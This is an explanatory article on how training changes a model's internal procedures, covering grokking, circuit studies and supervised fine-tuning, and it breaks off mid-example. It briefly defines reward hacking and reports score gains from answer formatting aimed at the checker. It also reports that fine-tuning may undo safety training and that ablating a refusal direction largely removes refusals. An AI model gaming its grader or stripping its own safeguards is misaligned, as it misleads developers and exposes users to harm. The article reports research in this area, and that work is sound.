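# How machine learning systems change internally when trained to raise a single score

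## What does it mean for a trained system to change its internal processes?

Machine learning is a way of making software without anyone writing out the steps for the task. Engineers build a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, and run a training process that repeatedly changes the weights to move one measured quantity, the objective, in the desired direction. Training lowers objectives called losses and raises objectives called rewards. Often the objective is based on a score that a grader (a program, a model or a person) gives the system's output. Large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are made this way.

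Training raises a score by changing the system's weights, which determine how it computes its answers. The system may have learned a new method, begun to use an existing method more often, memorised the test, or started reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. Engineers cannot tell which of these happened from the score alone, so they have to investigate further.

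### Weights, activations, features and circuits

Most of the evidence on language models concerns transformers, the dominant type of neural network used for them. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer uses these lists to compute updates, which it adds to them. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers computed along the way are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

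A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on how the model expresses it. In practice, a feature is usually a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. Researchers have found a direction that makes a model more likely to refuse a request when they add it and less likely when they remove it, though the model may also represent refusal elsewhere. Tools such as sparse autoencoders search for these directions automatically. A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out one procedure. In one well-studied circuit, two attention heads together detect a pattern from earlier in the text and continue it.

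Nobody designs these circuits. For each weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the objective would rise if that weight alone grew a little. A gradient step then moves every weight a short way uphill:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × slope

If the slope is 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight grows by 0.002. (For a loss, the sign flips and the weight shrinks by 0.002.) Training repeats this step many times. The engineers choose the objective, the data and the step size, but the circuits are whatever these small updates happen to produce. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". If a crude shortcut and a sound method raise the objective equally, nothing in the formula favours the sound one.

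### The stages of training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual training sequence for a language model. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of mostly web text. A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, when the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it supplied the right name and then continued with stray dates and gambling legislation.

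Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example answers, so the model imitates them. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has chosen the one they prefer. Developers can train a separate reward model on these pairs, then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the weights to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

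In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can score attempts at mathematics and code. In the standard form, given in *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the reward is 1 if the output matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training maximises the average reward.

Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs, and some ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning (RL). RL's share of training has since grown a great deal. Some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, so "before training" can mean many things. Below, "base model" means the model just before the training stage being studied, and "checkpoint" means a copy of the model saved during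 training.

The common algorithm for RL with checked answers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used for its R1 reasoning model. The model writes a group of answers to one question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, the right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, and a cap limits how much one batch of answers can change any probability. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

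Many RL set-ups also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood when the stage began. The measure of drift is KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = sum over outputs of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the old model answers "yes" half the time and the new one 90% of the time. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the models were identical. Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, though practitioners often call it one. According to Lambert, many RL recipes for reasoning now leave out the KL penalty.

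A second measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. It can distinguish models that score the same on a single attempt. For example, a model with an even chance on every problem and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four independent attempts, the first model reaches 94%, because it fails a problem only when all four attempts fail, while the second stays at 50%. Puri and colleagues observe that post-training often collapses a model's spread of answers onto one dominant answer, in which case further attempts mostly repeat it.

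### Four levels of description

One can describe a change in a model at the level of its weights, activations, procedures or behaviour. A model can change at some of these levels without changing at others.

Raw differences in weights and activations between two checkpoints can overstate how much a model has changed internally. Barez and colleagues explain that the list of numbers a transformer keeps for each token has no preferred coordinates. An engineer could rotate the whole coordinate system and adjust the surrounding weights to match. This would change nearly every weight and the numbers in those lists, but the activations inside the attention and perceptron components would stay the same, and the model would give exactly the same outputs.

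A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba that often reasons by writing Python code it cannot run. Prompting the model to reason in code raised its test score significantly. Without changing the weights, the prompt changed the activations and, through them, the procedure the model used.

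Two networks can behave identically while using different procedures. A network that adds two-digit numbers from a memorised table and one that carries digits will agree on every sum in the table, so no test confined to those sums can tell them apart, though a three-digit sum might. A tiny change in the weights can also have a large visible effect. If a model choosing between two answers always prints the more likely one, raising an answer's probability from 49% to 51% changes the output. Anyone who claims that training changed a model's reasoning therefore needs to say whether they mean its weights, its procedure or its behaviour, and to give evidence from that level.

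### An invented example

Suppose a model has two procedures for word problems. Procedure A writes down an equation and solves it, and gets 90% of problems right. Procedure B guesses from the look of the problem and gets 40% right. The model uses A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, regardless of the problem. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, which is 50%.

Suppose the system makes 100 attempts, earning a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.5, and subtracting it gives +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. (This leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.) The system uses procedure A in 20 attempts and gets 18 right and 2 wrong, for a total of +8. It uses procedure B in the other 80 and gets 32 right and 48 wrong, for a total of −8. Although B produced more right answers than A, training makes the system less likely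 to use B, because B's success rate of 40% was below the average of 50%.

The model's choice depends on two raw numbers, called logits, which a standard formula (the softmax) turns into probabilities. The slope of the score with respect to each logit is the procedure's probability times the gap between its success rate and the overall score:

- for A: 0.20 × (0.90 − 0.50) = +0.08
- for B: 0.80 × (0.40 − 0.50) = −0.08

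These are averages over the 100 attempts. With a learning rate of 1, a single step raises A's share from 20% to about 22.7% and the score from 50% to 51.3%. A's share reaches 90% after about twenty steps.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the model uses A | 20% | 90% |
| Problems on which the model uses B | 80% | 10% |
| Success rate of A | 90% | 90% |
| Success rate of B | 40% | 40% |
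| Overall score | 50% | 85% |

Training raised the score by 35 points by changing how often the system chooses each procedure, without improving either one. The KL divergence between the new choice probabilities and the old is about 1.15. If every problem is equally hard and attempts are independent, pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, rises from 94% to just under 100%. The gain is therefore 35 points with one attempt but only about six with four.

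The example is simplified because it holds the success rates fixed. GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every token in that answer, so it affects the steps within a procedure as well as the choice of procedure. Measurement is needed to tell whether those steps improve.

Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted models' answers to number puzzles, long sums and hard mathematics problems into patterns of reasoning, and compared how often the models used each pattern before and after reinforcement learning (RL). To measure a pattern's success rate, they gave the models the opening of an answer in that pattern and let them finish it. RL moved the models towards the patterns with higher success rates. The success rates themselves often changed little, most clearly in a puzzle where the goal is to make a target number from a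 few given ones. The sorting is a weakness, since another language model did it for two of the three kinds of task, and the researchers want the patterns validated further.

They also derived that, if success rates stay fixed and a KL penalty of strength β applies, such training ends with each pattern's probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(success rate/β). In the invented example, with a β of about 0.14, the model would end up using A 90% of the time. With a more typical β of 0.001, it would use A almost always.

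Qwen2.5-Math-7B closely resembles the invented case in some respects. Shao and colleagues found that it reasoned in code on 65% of the problems in a standard mathematics test. It got 60.9% of those right and 28.0% of the others, for an overall score of 49.4%. After RL it used code on more than 90% of problems, even when the rewards were random. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. In a later revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to the cap in GRPO, which can amplify the model's existing habits when the rewards carry no information.

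The shift to code cannot explain the whole gain, though. If the success rate of code reasoning had stayed at 60.9%, a model that used only code would have scored 60.9%, but random rewards raised this one to 70.8%, so something else also improved. Part of the remaining gain may come from putting the final answer where the checker looks for it, since a reward for that alone added 13.8 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training triggers recall of memorised answers in place of general reasoning. Training also doesn't always favour code. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that the gain in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model came mainly from a switch from code to ordinary language.

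When a model's score goes up, did training build something new, or did it redirect problems to a procedure the model already had? How could anyone tell, if the score is 85% in both cases? And does the gain carry over to other models and problems? Random rewards mostly failed to help models from other families. On a 2025 mathematics contest written after the models' training data ended, every substitute for correct rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The invented model could do worse, because on problems where A succeeds 30% of the time and B 80%, its new habit would cut the score from 70% to 35%.

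## How can a new procedure form while the score stands still?

The clearest evidence that training can build a new procedure comes from very small networks that learn arithmetic from random starting weights. Researchers train the network on some of the possible sums and keep the rest for testing. The network soon gets every training sum right, so its training score can't rise any further, but it gets most test sums wrong, as it would if it had only memorised the answers. After thousands more passes through the same training sums, its accuracy on the test sums climbs to almost 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump, called grokking, in 2022.

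In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes before, during and after the jump. They trained a single-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like the hours on a clock. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy approached 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

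The training included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In effect, weight decay adds a second term to the loss:

total = prediction loss + constant × sum of squared weights

Once the network answers every training sum correctly and confidently, the prediction loss is close to zero and hardly changes. Training can still lower the total loss, which includes a penalty for large weights, by finding smaller weights that give the same answers. So the weights can keep changing long after the score has levelled off.

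### Addition by rotation

The finished network adds numbers by turning them into angles. With a modulus of 5, for example, each number is 72° further around a circle than the one before, since 360° / 5 = 72°. The sum 3 + 4 is seven steps, which end at the same point as two steps, because 7 is 2 modulo 5.

1. The network looks up the position of each number on the circle, as a cosine and a sine. The number 3 sits at 216°, or (−0.81, −0.59), and 4 sits at 288°, or (0.31, −0.95).
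2. The attention and perceptron layers combine these using the school formulas for adding angles. The cosine of the total is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81. The sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. Those are the coordinates of 144°.
3. The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every possible answer. The logit for answer c is the cosine of the difference, cos(144° − 72° × c), which is largest when the two angles match.

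The network repeats this on several circles at once. On a second circle each number might be a step of 144°, so that counting from 0 to 4 goes round twice as fast. Researchers call the number of turns the frequency. The network adds up the results:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle with 72° steps | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Circle with 144° steps | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
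| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The right answer gets the maximum score on both circles, while each wrong answer scores far below it on at least one. The right answer leads the closest wrong answer by 0.69 with one circle and by 2.5 with two. Extra circles matter much more with a modulus of 113, where a single circle would give the right answer 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.998. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies.

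They tested this explanation by ablation, removing parts of the network to see what those parts do. When they kept only the waves at the five key frequencies in the network's outputs, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When they instead removed the ten directions that carry those frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each) from the perceptron activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

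### What happened before the jump

Knowing the five frequencies, the team could go back through the saved checkpoints and ask how much of the rotation procedure was already there. They defined two progress measures, meaning quantities that change steadily ahead of an abrupt change in behaviour and have a causal link to it:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the outputs except the key frequencies. It falls as the rotation procedure becomes able to do the task alone.
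- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training sums after deleting only the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for sums that it had previously memorised.

These divide the training run into three phases:

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | Falls | Flat and low | Low |
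| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, training and test loss both stay nearly flat while the network shifts from stored answers to rotation, even on the sums it already gets right. The sum of squared weights falls during this phase and drops sharply in the next, which suggests that weight decay drives the change.

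The jump comes late because the memorising weights are still there, and they produce wrong answers on unseen sums. As an invented example, suppose they raise the logit of one wrong answer by 5. The rotation circuit's contribution to the right answer can grow from 0 to 4.9 while the network still gets the sum wrong, but at 5.1 the network gets it right. Meanwhile, weight decay shrinks the memorising weights, so the rotation circuit needs to contribute less to outweigh them. Many sums cross this threshold at around the same time, so test accuracy jumps even though the network changes gradually.

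Someone watching this network at epoch 5,000 could not have used restricted loss as a warning, because the key frequencies were identified by studying the finished network. Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that the measures apply only to small networks on one task and cannot predict when a jump will occur. The measures do show that a procedure that will later solve the task can form while the score, even the test score, stays flat.

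### Competition between circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training replaces a memorised table that already gives a perfect training score because the general procedure is more efficient. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits, and therefore confident answers, with small weights. A memorising circuit has to store every extra training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a circuit that can add handles new sums without changing.

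As an invented example, suppose the general circuit needs squared weights totalling 600, however many examples there are. The memorising circuit needs 400 for the first 1,000 examples and 250 for each further 1,000. Memorising then takes less squared weight than the general circuit below 1,800 examples and more above that point, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Above it, training can lower the total loss by moving weight from the memorising circuit to the general one. There is a delay only if the general circuit is also slower to learn. In a simplified simulation of two competing circuits, the delay disappeared when the team made both equally quick to learn.

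The theory led to several predictions, which the team tested on addition modulo 113:

- **Cost of memorising.** Networks trained on random answers, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence as the dataset grew. Generalising networks did not. Individual runs varied a lot, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some generalising ones.
- **Ungrokking.** The team took a network that could do every sum and went on training it on a small subset of them. Below a certain subset size, its accuracy on the other sums collapsed to nearly zero. As predicted, the threshold was sharp and did not depend on the strength of weight decay.
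- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture. In at least 6 of 200 runs, test accuracy rose late and settled at a middling level, such as 83%. The theory allowed for this result but did not require it.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these, because few people would have guessed it without the theory. The extra training used only a subset of the earlier sums, all with correct answers, and the network could already do every one. A network can therefore lose a general procedure, as well as gain one, while its training score stays perfect.

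The theory's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay, but other researchers have seen grokking without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar, weaker effect, and they accept that their explanation is incomplete. The theory also relies on a clear gap between memorisation, which is learned quickly but uses weights inefficiently, and generalisation, which is learned more slowly but is more efficient. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with widely varying speeds and efficiencies, in which case there may be no single jump.

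### Equal scores from different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and reported two general procedures that both reached 100% test accuracy. They call the rotation method the Clock. A network whose attention they had fixed at a constant value instead used what they call the Pizza, which averages the positions of the two numbers and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

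In the worked example, the midpoint between 3 and 4 is (−0.25, −0.77), at an angle of 252°. Doubling that gives 504°, or 144° after subtracting a full turn, the same angle as before. But the midpoint lies inside the circle, 0.81 from the centre. For 1 and 3 the distance is only 0.31, so the signal is weaker. If two numbers were exactly opposite each other, their midpoint would be the centre, which has no direction.

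As expected, the Pizza network was more confident about some pairs of numbers than others, depending on the gap between them. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With only that circle, the network was 33% accurate and failed completely at certain gaps. The full network was 100% accurate because it combined several circles that were weak at different gaps.

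Many networks fitted neither description. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100%, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the team did not decode.

Researchers have since disputed how different the Clock and the Pizza are. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of networks and also examined two of Zhong and colleagues' published models. They found the Pizza's disc of averaged points in both kinds of network, and concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat all these solutions as versions of one scheme, in which each frequency narrows the answer down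 to a set of near matches and the network outputs the number that is in every set. This is similar to identifying a number from its remainders after several divisions.

Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe a procedure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also studied a network that receives the two numbers side by side instead of added together. Its neurons form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, while those in the other networks form a disc. The researchers count both as one family because the disc is a flattened torus. But confidence depends on the gap between the numbers only in the disc networks, so someone who wants to know which sums a damaged network would get wrong has good reason to count them separately.

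In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two ways of shuffling five objects and find the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. They reported that the networks represent each shuffle as a matrix and multiply the matrices, a method that includes rotation on a circle as a special case. All the networks formed circuits from the same family, but the random starting weights affected which circuits formed, how many and in what order. In one run, the first circuit appeared around epoch 250 and the second around epoch 50,000.

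Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and came to a different conclusion. In their account, groups of neurons compute whether a particular object ends up in a particular position. With five objects and five positions, 25 such facts are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Both teams supported their accounts by intervening on the networks. When Chughtai and colleagues removed everything from the outputs that their account didn't predict, the test loss fell by 70%. This shows they had found the parts of the output that matter, but it doesn't establish how the network computed them, even though the networks had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task. Claims about the exact algorithm inside a large language model therefore deserve more caution than claims about which parts of the model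 affect its answers.

### Newer theory and larger models

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains more of how the rotation circuit starts to form in two-layer networks. At the start, each neuron's random weights contain a faint trace of every frequency. During training, the frequency with the largest initial strength and the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it is the only one left in that neuron. The proofs cover simplified training conditions, but the experiments show the same pattern in a more standard network. The procedure is new in the sense that the untrained network could not add, but training builds it by amplifying traces that were there by chance.

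He et al. describe the weights in terms of frequencies from the outset, so their theory cannot explain why training on these sums should lead to frequencies at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out this gap and tries to derive the frequencies from the statistics of the training data. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that earlier work also left open why the delay is so long.

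The delay depends on the size of the network. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how long small transformers learning modular division take to generalise. They separately measured how long the networks take to memorise an equivalent set of random answers. Larger networks memorise much faster. According to the paper's fitted formula, a network with room for twice the data needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise it, while one with room for ten times the data needs about 37.

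Small networks generalised with no delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise everything. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising, although the predicted size was off by a systematic amount. The formulas also implied that for moduli above about 168, no size of network would grok consistently. At moduli of 197 and 199, no tested size showed a delay in all ten runs. A long plateau therefore arises because the network memorises faster than it generalises. A network can also form a general procedure without a plateau, in which case its training and test scores improve together.

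Progress measures have also become simpler. In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) track the average distance between the network's internal representations of neighbouring numbers, such as 5 and 6. They report that this distance follows the test loss closely, and it can be calculated without knowing the final frequencies. The measure still assumes that the inputs are numbers in a known order, so it would not transfer directly to a task such as learning to write code. They also produced grokking in ResNet-18, a much deeper image-recognition network, but had to design a dataset for the purpose.

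There is less evidence from language models. Their pretraining has no natural division into training and test examples, and it rarely repeats data. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained models with 35 million to 130 million weights on web text and tested them on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. As a partial substitute for the missing division, they separated the pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text from those whose phrase did not.

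On five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the phrases in the training text before they reached it on the other phrases. Random divisions of the same examples rarely produced a lag this long. Over this period, a direction inside the models, calculated from the first group, became better at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the second. A few attention heads also came to link the word being tested to the earlier word that determines its form.

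This looks like a general rule taking over from familiar phrases, but it resembles grokking only loosely. The team chose kinds of grammar in which they could measure a transition, and one of those six showed no lag. A language model's overall loss normally keeps falling this early in pretraining, so any plateau is in one skill, not in the training score. Phrases that appear in web text also tend to contain more common words, so they may simply have been easier to learn. These models, like the arithmetic networks, started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many working procedures.

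## Does supervised fine-tuning build new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

Two early studies, from 2023 and 2024, concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly adjusts procedures the model already has. Later studies used harder tasks and finer measurements, and found larger changes.

### A wrapper around an intact ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. In their main experiment, they pretrained models on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter appears in a string. In the most skewed version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a and 0.1% for b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's. They also planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data. Each of those strings had exactly one more b than a's,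 so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

The lopsided model learned the shortcut, so it did well on strings with the planted pattern and badly on the rest. When the team deleted just 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count a's again and got worse at its new task. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. Jain and colleagues call the small added part, here the "add one" step, a wrapper, and the ability to count a's remains underneath it.

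Training the models to count a's again took between 100 and 1,000 steps if pretraining had included plenty of b's. The lopsided model needed about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count only b's needed 4,500, and succeeded only with a higher learning rate. The old ability therefore gave a large head start when pretraining had included plenty of b's, but a modest one in the lopsided case. The wrapper result also depends on a low fine-tuning learning rate. In the lopsided case, the probe recovered the old count less well when this rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate than when it was a hundredth.

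The team repeated the reversal on small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned six copies to stop writing plot twists. Four still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories, so their quick recovery proves little. The other two got down to 12%, the same as a control model whose pretraining contained no twists. After 30 steps of training on twists, those two wrote them in 44% and 56% of stories, compared with 31% for the control. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally undo a model's safety training by fine-tuning it for something unrelated. Their experiments make that plausible, but the team did not test it on a chat model.

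### The same circuit, working better

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in the language model Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", so the next word should be "apple". Two of the versions were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, yet they did the task much better than the original model.

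To find the circuit, the team ran Llama-7B on a scrambled prompt, copied activations along one path from that run into a normal run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. Repeating this for many paths led them to 72 attention heads, which work in four stages:

1. Some heads collect information where the box's label first appears.
2. A second group works out the position of the right object in the list.
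3. A third group passes that position to the end of the prompt.
4. The last group fetches the object from that position.

The team then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% | 100% |
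| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (small add-on matrices) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less, and guessing among the boxes would score 14%. Each group of heads also did the same job in all four models. Copying the outputs of the fetching heads from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that model's level, so most of the improvement is in the last stage.

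The circuit did grow, though. When the team searched for it afresh in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, roughly the original 72 plus about a hundred more. The extra heads did the same four jobs, so the procedure was unchanged.

### Tasks the base model did badly

In both of these studies, the model already had an ability useful for the new task. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, argued that in such cases fine-tuning needs to do little more than strengthen the existing ability. They instead chose mathematical tasks that models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights did badly, and fine-tuned the models directly on them. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.2% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 15.7% to 91.5% on continuing a number sequence, and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples.

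In the circuits Wang and colleagues studied, the nodes are attention heads and perceptron layers, and the edges are the connections between them. Their search method, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if an edge carried the activations from an altered problem. They kept the top 5% of edges by this estimate at each checkpoint. Between checkpoints, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most of the edges that changed were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The pattern was the same whether they trained all the weights or used LoRA, which trains only small added matrices.

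Part of the gap between edges and nodes comes from the counting method. A node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does, so nine of a head's ten connections could be replaced and the head would still count as unchanged.

Noise in the circuit search is a bigger worry. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran this kind of search on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-weight Llama model. Small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits, with no training in between. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares EAP-IG with another search method on five models and reports that the two methods' circuits share only 28% to 60% of their edges. Some of the edge changes that Wang and colleagues counted may therefore come from the measurement rather than from fine-tuning.

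There is some evidence that the edge changes help locate where training matters, at least on some tasks, although they don't show what the new procedure is. Giving extra trainable capacity to the five layers where the most edges had changed produced 82.7% accuracy on the sums up to 300, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the same capacity. The advantage was about ten points on number sequences but only half a point on multiplication and division.

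The choice of task could explain much of the disagreement with the earlier work. Llama-7B answered 66% of the box questions correctly before any fine-tuning, so it already had a working procedure that modest adjustments could improve. A model that gets 18% of sums right has no reliable procedure to strengthen, so training can gain more by connecting its parts differently. This fits Jain and colleagues' results, in which a model that had seen many b's in pretraining learned to count them properly during fine-tuning, even when most of the new data contained the shortcut.

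But the studies differ in other ways too. Prakash and colleagues traced what groups of heads do when testing a skill that the arithmetic training did not target, while Wang and colleagues counted edges when testing the skills they had trained. The two studies roughly agree about nodes, since both found that most of the original ones remained and that training added some. A cleaner test would apply one method to one model, on tasks that differ only in how well the model performs them before training.

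Wang and colleagues also found signs of reuse on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved only 0.9%. The circuit for these problems shared 69 of its 100 strongest edges with the merged circuits for the two separate steps. For comparison, the circuits for addition and multiplication shared 51 with each other. This suggests that the circuit for the harder task draws partly on connections that serve the simpler ones.

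### Old features in new roles

A circuit can keep its parts while the information passing through them changes. Researchers study that information with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to those models' chat versions. If fine-tuning had replaced most of the features, the old dictionaries should have fitted the chat models badly. The fit worsened by only 7% to 8%, and most of that was due to the switch from web text to chat text.

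The chat models used this dictionary differently. Galichin and colleagues gave both versions of a model the same text and selected the tokens on which their activations differed most, between 13% and 17% of the total. On those tokens, the two versions shared only 10% to 50% of their active features. The team calls this feature drift, meaning that existing features become active in new contexts or at new strengths.

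They tested the idea on refusal in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. Subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones gives a refusal direction. The team listed the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and made a second list for the base model. Only five features appeared on both. They then built an approximate refusal direction from each list and tried it out in the chat model:

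| | Built from the chat model's list | Built from the base model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests after removing the direction (100% before) | About 10% | About 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after adding the direction | About 50% | Under 5% |

The features on the chat model's list come from a dictionary learned on the base model, so the ingredients of refusal existed before fine-tuning. They are not the whole of it, however. The approximate direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the true one, which means it captured about a quarter (0.51²) of the true direction's squared length. The remainder could include something new, and a dictionary built from the base model is a poor tool for finding it. (Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from both models, can search for new features more directly.)

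One of the two models also received the requests in a chat template and the other as plain text, so format may explain some of the difference between the lists. Chat models also usually go through preference training as well as SFT, so SFT may not be the only cause. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* attributes a similar pattern to SFT itself, reporting that training on reasoning repurposed features that the base and finetuned models shared and suppressed some that only the base model used.

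### Similar activations, different features

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared two ways of measuring the same change caused by fine-tuning. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small model already trained to follow instructions, on language inference, school mathematics, refusing harmful requests and using software tools. Chopra used 50 examples for tool use and 2,000 for each of the other tasks.

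Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning perpendicular. In every layer that Chopra checked, the activations before and after fine-tuning had a similarity of at least 0.96. After a sparse autoencoder (SAE) had turned them into features, the similarity in a late layer was 0.56 for language inference, 0.71 for both mathematics and refusal, and 0.87 for tool use.

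A small invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose an activation has four numbers. The first is a large offset that is nearly the same for every token, and the other three are the strengths of three features:

- before fine-tuning: (10, 2, 2, 0)
- after fine-tuning: (10, 2, 0, 2)

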